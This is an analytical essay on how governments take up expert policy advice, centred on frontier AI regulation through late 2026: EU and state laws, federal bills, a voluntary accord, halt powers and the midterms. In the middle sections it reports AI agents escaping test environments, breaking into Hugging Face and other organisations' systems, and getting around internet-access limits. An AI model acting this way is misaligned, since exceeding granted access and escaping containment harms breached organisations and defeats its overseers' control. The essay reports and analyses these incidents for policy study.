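Congress enacted several recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. One was a plan for public computing resources shared by academic AI researchers, which led to a pilot in 2024. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry and set up a technology directorate in the National Science Foundation, a smaller version of the independent foundation the commission wanted. The commission was only one influence on that act. A worldwide chip shortage and rivalry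 with China had already persuaded many legislators, and the chip industry lobbied for the money.

Congress did not create the academy that the commission proposed for training government technologists, or come close to raising spending on non-defence AI research to 32 billion dollars a year by 2026. The measures that passed mostly provided money and created new offices, and AI developers would have wanted to stop very few of them. They are therefore weak evidence of how Congress treats advice to restrain developers. Enactment also does not show that a recommendation was fully carried out. The research pilot, for example, had far less money than its planners thought a full version would need.

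### Trials on cities and mayors

These counts can't show why officials adopted one recommendation and not another, because the recommendations differ in so many ways. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos had unusually good data for studying this, from 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to how governments communicate, such as rewording a letter about an unpaid bill. They had chosen to take part and had results from their own residents, so lack of interest or relevant evidence should have been a smaller obstacle to adoption than usual.

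DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up with the 67 city departments that took part in the trials and found that cities had adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted the change 25 per cent of the time even when the trial's estimate was negative, meaning that the new version seemed to do worse.

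The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a letter or message that the city already sent. Cities kept roughly two-thirds of those changes, compared with about one in eight when the trial had introduced a new message. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage costs are unlikely to explain the gap. They think organisational inertia probably explains it. A city that posts a tax reminder every March will keep using the improved wording unless somebody changes it back, whereas a new text message goes out again only if somebody decides to send it, and the person who ran the trial may have moved to another job. Researchers and practitioners who were asked to predict the results expected evidence to matter more than it did.

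This measures implementation, and nobody in these cities had a strong reason to fight a reworded letter. If cities do not adopt a change this small three times out of four, opposition from companies cannot be the only reason that advice fails. For the invented panel, this suggests that adding AI incidents to a reporting system officials already run would work better than asking them to start a new one.

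Evidence had more effect in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and gave more weight to larger studies. In another, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

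Some advice fails because officials haven't heard it, and Hjort and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why governments miss effective policies. A short briefing costs little, and 10 extra adopters in every 100 is a good return. But most mayors did not change what they were doing, even though the policy was simple and brought in revenue. The result is more consistent with the American one than it first appears, because the Brazilian mayors lacked information that the American cities already had. Once officials have that information, other obstacles matter more. Neither experiment tested a policy with powerful opponents.

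### What an adoption rate leaves out

An adoption rate gives every recommendation equal weight. Suppose the invented panel makes ten recommendations to reduce an AI risk that it scores at 100 points. Eight are cheap steps, such as appointing a coordinator or publishing guidance, and each would lower the risk by 2 points. The other two would require developers to pass independent tests and to pay for any harm their models cause, and each would lower the risk by 30 points.

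| What the government adopts | Adoption rate | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The eight cheap steps | 80% | 84 |
| Only the two costly rules | 20% | 40 |
| All ten | 100% | 24 |

In this invented example, a government that adopts the eight easy steps can announce that it has followed 80 per cent of the advice, yet 84 per cent of the risk remains. If a quarter of those steps later lapse, as about a quarter of the Solarium Commission's implemented measures did in a year, the remaining risk rises to 88 per cent. Governments do tend to take the easy steps first. One Solarium recommendation not yet adopted would make companies liable for security flaws in the products they sell, which could change how carefully they write all of their software. Ma and Montgomery listed it in 2024 among their ten priorities for the next administration and Congress. President Biden took a much milder step in January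 2025, when he ordered federal contractors to submit proof that their software was secure. President Trump removed that requirement in June.

Advisers also affect the adoption rate by choosing what to recommend. One of the Solarium Commission's directors told FDD that the staff wrote every recommendation "with political compromise in mind", and a commissioner said members considered whether a divisive proposal was worth the damage it might do to the rest of the report. This was probably good tactics. But a commission that leaves out its most contentious idea will have a higher adoption rate than one that includes it and loses, even if governments treat both the same way. Splitting one popular proposal into five parts would also raise the rate.

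Advisers who grade the uptake of their own recommendations can also bias the count, in either direction. GAO uses its implementation rate to measure its own performance, so it has some reason to be generous when deciding what counts as implemented. CSC 2.0 wants Congress to restore cyber budgets, so it has a reason to publicise setbacks. These incentives can affect even honest grading, because many cases are borderline. A count would be more useful if advisers stated, before the government responded, how much each recommendation should reduce the risk, and if someone else were paid to check five years later what was still working.

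## What has become of AI policy advice so far

Most advice on frontier AI is too recent to check whether it has lasted five years, but five recommendations come up often enough to trace through the stages of uptake. Advisers want developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, publish how they manage the risks, report serious incidents, and let outsiders audit them. They also want an authority with the power to halt a dangerous model. The table shows how far each recommendation had got by early December 2026.

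| Recommendation | European Union | US states | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Legal duty since August 2025 | California makes large developers publish how they test, but sets no test of its own | Developers had to share results under an order of 2023, revoked in January 2025; reviews are now voluntary |
| Transparency | Legal duty since August 2025 | In force in California; starts in New York in January 2027 | In bills |
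| Incident reporting | Legal duty since August 2025 | Within 15 days in California; within 72 hours in New York from January 2027 | In bills |
| Outside audit | Part of a voluntary code | In California's vetoed 2024 bill, but not in its 2025 law | In bills and a voluntary accord |
| Power to halt a model | Available since August 2026 for models on the European market | In California's vetoed 2024 bill | In bills |

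### Europe's early law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. No AI disaster had happened by then, though legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made their abilities obvious. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of the Act, and signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the code gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The invented panel's three-day deadline would fall between these two deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the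 code in 2025, and Meta refused.

From August 2026, the Act also lets the Commission fine a developer or order a model off the European market. This is the closest any of these places comes to a power to halt. But it covers models that companies offer in Europe, and the best-known AI incident of 2026 began in an American company's internal tests.

Europe has postponed another part of the Act. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had a fair complaint, because the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) attributed the proposed delay to growing geopolitical competition and saw it as a sign that a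 law meant to be future-proof was already wavering.

In mid-2024 they had also questioned 29 European specialists, who agreed that the durability of AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical detail. The panel included very few people from industry, so it may have underrated complaints about the text of the rules. The delay still supports the panel's main point, since the high-risk rules stalled after parliament had passed them. The duties for frontier models survived, but the Commission has been able to enforce them for only a few months.

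### California's second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill than the state's current law. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. DeepSeek soon made the bill's cost threshold look dated.

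That month Newsom also asked three experts to advise him on guardrails. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the report under the experts' direction. It took no position on any particular bill, but recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that governments collect reports of harm from models in use. The final version appeared on 17 June 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to reflect the report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, 104 days after the report appeared and exactly a year after the veto.

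SB 53 applies mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days (or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require outside audits or an off switch.

This is one of the cases so far in which expert advice became law most quickly, and it happened without a disaster. But Newsom had asked for the advice, and after the veto he had a political reason to sign something. The experts also did not recommend the most contentious ideas. Their report supports third-party assessment, but its discussion of evaluators focuses on protecting them from legal trouble, which costs developers far less than compulsory audits would.

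New York's bill was weakened more before it became law. The RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, passed the legislature in June 2025 with fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. It would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fines to 1 million and 3 million dollars and dropped the ban. Once the law takes effect, companies will still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

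By June 2026 congressional staff were listing Illinois (SB 315), California and New York as states with frontier safety laws. Bommasani and colleagues had noted a year earlier that Illinois legislators were considering annual outside audits. Most state AI laws deal with narrower subjects, and most state AI bills fail. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became law.

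### Washington before July 2026

Federal advice had already gone through nearly all five stages once. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did not need a vote in Congress because it was an executive order.

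Trump's administration then tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. The usual method is preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump responded in December with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would place few burdens on companies.

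None of this repealed the state laws, and by the summer some members of Congress wanted federal requirements too. In early June Trump set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a few days later that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released a 269-page draft bill. Large developers would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than a billion dollars of damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost them up to a million dollars a day. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

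All of this preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, so anyone judging how governments responded to the incidents has to subtract it.

### When agents left their test environments

From July 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing or training had reached computer systems they were not supposed to access. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Later in July, Anthropic said that its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and in September OpenAI disclosed further incidents.

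OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI also reportedly failed to notice the attack while it was happening. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, whether the deadline is three days or fifteen, so the invented panel's reporting rule would depend on another rule about monitoring.

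California's law was already in force, but it may not have covered the breach. It counts losing control of a model as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify some other way, for example because the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a closer fit. An incident can therefore be alarming enough to change the political debate without being covered by the law.

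### What the incidents caused

The clearest effects were inside the companies. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models, and the press reported that it had dropped a release planned for October. OpenAI also promised to isolate its test environments better and monitor its models' reasoning more closely. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training.

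These pauses did some of what a power to halt is meant to do, and they were presumably expensive. But the companies chose them, set their terms and could end them. OpenAI also kept pressing for speed while the breach was in the news. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July to argue for a quick rollout of the model that had just broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

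The effect on government is harder to isolate. Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, within days of OpenAI's admission, but the draft had been public for seven weeks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced their bill for a federal testing program in 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators asked for a vote on it in September and wrote that the rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

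Solender connects that month's activity in Congress mainly with public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress is usually away in August, which could explain part of the delay after the breach. But the breach alone did not produce a rush of legislation, and people inside the industry had to tell politicians what they thought it meant. This fits Gwern's point that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event.

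The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. California also passed new AI laws, and Anthropic used some wording from the state's recent legislation in its own federal bill. California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so work on the state's 2026 laws had probably started before July, although members can rewrite a bill until late August.

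Some proposals do look like direct responses, because they concern AI agents that hack. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want to let people sue the companies that build or operate such agents, and Trahan has a similar bill. A third proposal would have the government's standards institute write security rules for organisations that use agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes all three, and none has become law.

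### The White House accord

In mid-September few people expected Congress to do anything soon. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none of the safety bills seemed to have enough support. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said AI companies could "self-police". Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. The House then left for a six-week recess without acting.

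Two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it left room for later regulation. The incidents and the industry's warnings very probably helped bring it about, since Trump had shown so little interest in guardrails before.

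In terms of the five stages, the accord endorses outside audits without enacting them. It could lead to stronger measures if the audits find problems that companies refuse to fix, but it could also let politicians say they have dealt with the matter. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. A year spent on a voluntary scheme may therefore make a later compulsory one harder to run.

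### The July breach against the eight criteria

The eight criteria for a useful warning shot come from *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which does not apply them to the Hugging Face breach, so the marks below are open to argument.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Probably | Governments can still write rules, though nobody knows how long they have |
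| Visceral | No | Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, and daily life went on as usual |
| Sudden | Partly | The attack took a weekend, but the details came out over about six weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised many people, but security researchers had predicted something like it |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible |
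| Producing backlash | Partly | It strengthened calls for restraint, and also gave companies a reason to promote AI for defence |
| Response available | Partly | Several bills were ready, but their supporters disagreed and the president opposed binding rules |

The breach's main weakness was that it made little impression on ordinary people. In the same month, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. People notice that kind of harm, but nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part in it. If investigators had traced the attack to an AI agent, that one event would have been both noticeable to the public and attributable to AI, and it might have had much more influence.

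The framework's last criterion also covers whether governments have already tried the easy policies and found that they don't work. In July they had not. Voluntary reviews were a month old, and the accord came two months later. On this reasoning, Trump and Johnson would find it harder to answer a second incident with self-policing, because it would already have failed. That counts against Leicht's fear that a first shock will use up politicians' attention.

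By the framework's standards, this was a mediocre warning shot, and the response was mediocre too. That match does not confirm the framework, because people can easily rate an event low after seeing how little followed from it. If Congress had passed a strict law in October, a reader could have used the same facts to justify higher ratings for surprise and backlash.

### Who could halt a model

The power to halt a model has had the least success of the five recommendations in the United States, but by late 2026 several proposals included some version of it. The proposals differ greatly in how easily anyone could use that power.

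| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | The system is causing certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from one of three listed causes |
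| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the act itself | Advanced development would stop until a new department had staff and safety rules |

Anthropic's three causes are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused harm on that scale. After the July breach, officials could have used the power only if they persuaded a judge that something far worse was about to follow. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Companies have good reason to want a judge involved, since wrongly halting a model could cost a great deal, but a court hearing is slow when an agent has already escaped onto the internet.

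The last proposal is by far the most restrictive. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Developers could not train or modify the covered systems during the pause, and people who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions went to committee and remained there. An executive order from Trump, by contrast, rules out compulsory licensing before release.

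So a "power to halt" can mean anything from an emergency power that officials may never use to a halt that lasts until Congress's conditions are met. Counting both as the same recommendation would leave out most of what people are arguing about.

### What voters said in the autumn

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled Americans about AI in September. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling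 AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.

That last result made the subject less useful to Democrats than the other numbers suggest. Many of their candidates campaigned on data centres instead, where they could offer voters something specific. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who strongly opposed data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) counts this opposition among the forces that shaped key races.

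The change was visible before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he said that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had attacked the pause as one "in name only". He had endorsed a pause but at first failed to implement it, and in this case an opponent made sure that voters heard about it.

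Exit polls are a weaker guide to what voters want from AI policy. The 56 per cent who called the subject crucial or a major factor in their vote may have been thinking mainly of data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres alone, while Crowell & Moring say it was about both AI and data centres. The same poll found that 76 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The economy, fuel prices and corruption still ranked higher as factors in the vote.

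According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. But a new member of Congress could satisfy most of these voters by making data centres pay for their own electricity, which would do nothing about testing, audits or incident reports. AI development could slow if enough places refused to host data centres, although companies can build elsewhere.

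### The argument over state laws and committees

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they can decide which bills come to a vote. Even if every Democrat votes with the party, they need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto by Trump, they need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

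The election has already changed the argument about preemption. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules only a minimum. A state could then, for example, require developers to report incidents within three days even if federal law allowed five. Politico reported that she was also expanding incident reporting and adding audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. It also reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

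This gives states more freedom but makes the bill harder to pass. The industry stood to gain a single national standard, and some companies might have accepted audits in return. The trade group in Broadband Breakfast's report estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group's own economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is better evidence of how much the industry wants preemption than of the effect on the budget. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including those on incident reporting.

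Democrats also disagree about who should write the legislation. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, while Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both houses. Some of the Democrats who will lead existing committees objected, partly to protect their own authority. Van Hollen then challenged Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not said which arrangement he preferred.

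The dispute over a new committee matters because committees can block bills. A new one could develop expertise and settle disagreements between panels, but it could also delay bills. Van Hollen's plan tries to avoid the delay by leaving urgent bills with the existing committees. House members from both parties have also started an AI safety caucus, which plans to help Congress work out what happened in an incident. The caucus has no power over companies, but a group that already knows whom to call would be useful in the first days of a crisis.

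On 4 December AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

### Chip limits and the Nvidia scandal

The three AI bills closest to becoming federal law that week would make it harder for China to buy advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, and would help officials track where exported chips go. They had little to do with runaway agents and had been in development for months. A House committee had approved one of them by 42 votes to 2 in January. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, that got a related bill removed from the annual defence package.

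Nvidia was much weaker a year later. Lau and colleagues report that in November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at a Singapore company under investigation over restricted chips. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. Legislators from both parties then pressed to add three chip limits to the defence bill. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed to include all three, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

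This closely matches Kingdon's account of a policy window. But the window was opened by a scandal about espionage and one man's conduct, which revealed nothing new about what AI models can do. The breach at Hugging Face was far more relevant to the risks that AI safety advisers worry about, yet by December it had not moved any binding federal measure as far as the scandal had.

The difference in opposition probably matters more than the difference between the two events. Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the limits threatened less of its business than they once had. Chip limits also burden a foreign rival, whereas audits and halts burden American developers. That makes chip limits easier to support, even for politicians who think AI should advance as fast as possible, so their success is weak evidence that domestic rules will pass. The limits could still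 help a future agreement by making chips easier to trace, as Barnett recommends.

### Early laws and missing restraints

The record on AI policy so far supports the view that societies act in time. The EU legislated before any AI catastrophe, three American states followed, and the main federal safety bill was already in draft before the July breach. The US did not act on Born's warning about derivatives until after a financial crisis. Governments have mostly listened to AI advisers sooner, and SB 53 is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments act *only* after visible harm.

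People who think governments avoid costly restraint can point to what those laws leave out. The two California bills are the best comparison because they had the same author and went to the same governor. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which required audits and an off switch, and signed SB 53, which required neither. In New York, Hochul removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Several large developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so requiring them to do so changed less than it seems to. Cost may not be the only reason for Newsom's veto, since he also objected to how SB 1047 chose which models to cover, but SB 53 still uses the computing power used to train a model as one of its criteria.

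The first group is right about when governments acted, and the second is right about how much they asked of companies. Advisers who wanted incident reports have been fairly successful, but those who wanted an authority that could in practice stop a dangerous training run have got almost nothing beyond proposals. Even Europe's power applies only once a model is on the market.

It is too soon to say that the 2026 incidents failed to change this. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, and by 4 December fewer than five months had gone by since the breach. Purser told AP that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because the states were pressing Congress. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, and those states can pass laws without Trump's signature. However, the next binding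 change, New York's reporting duty, was passed before the incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
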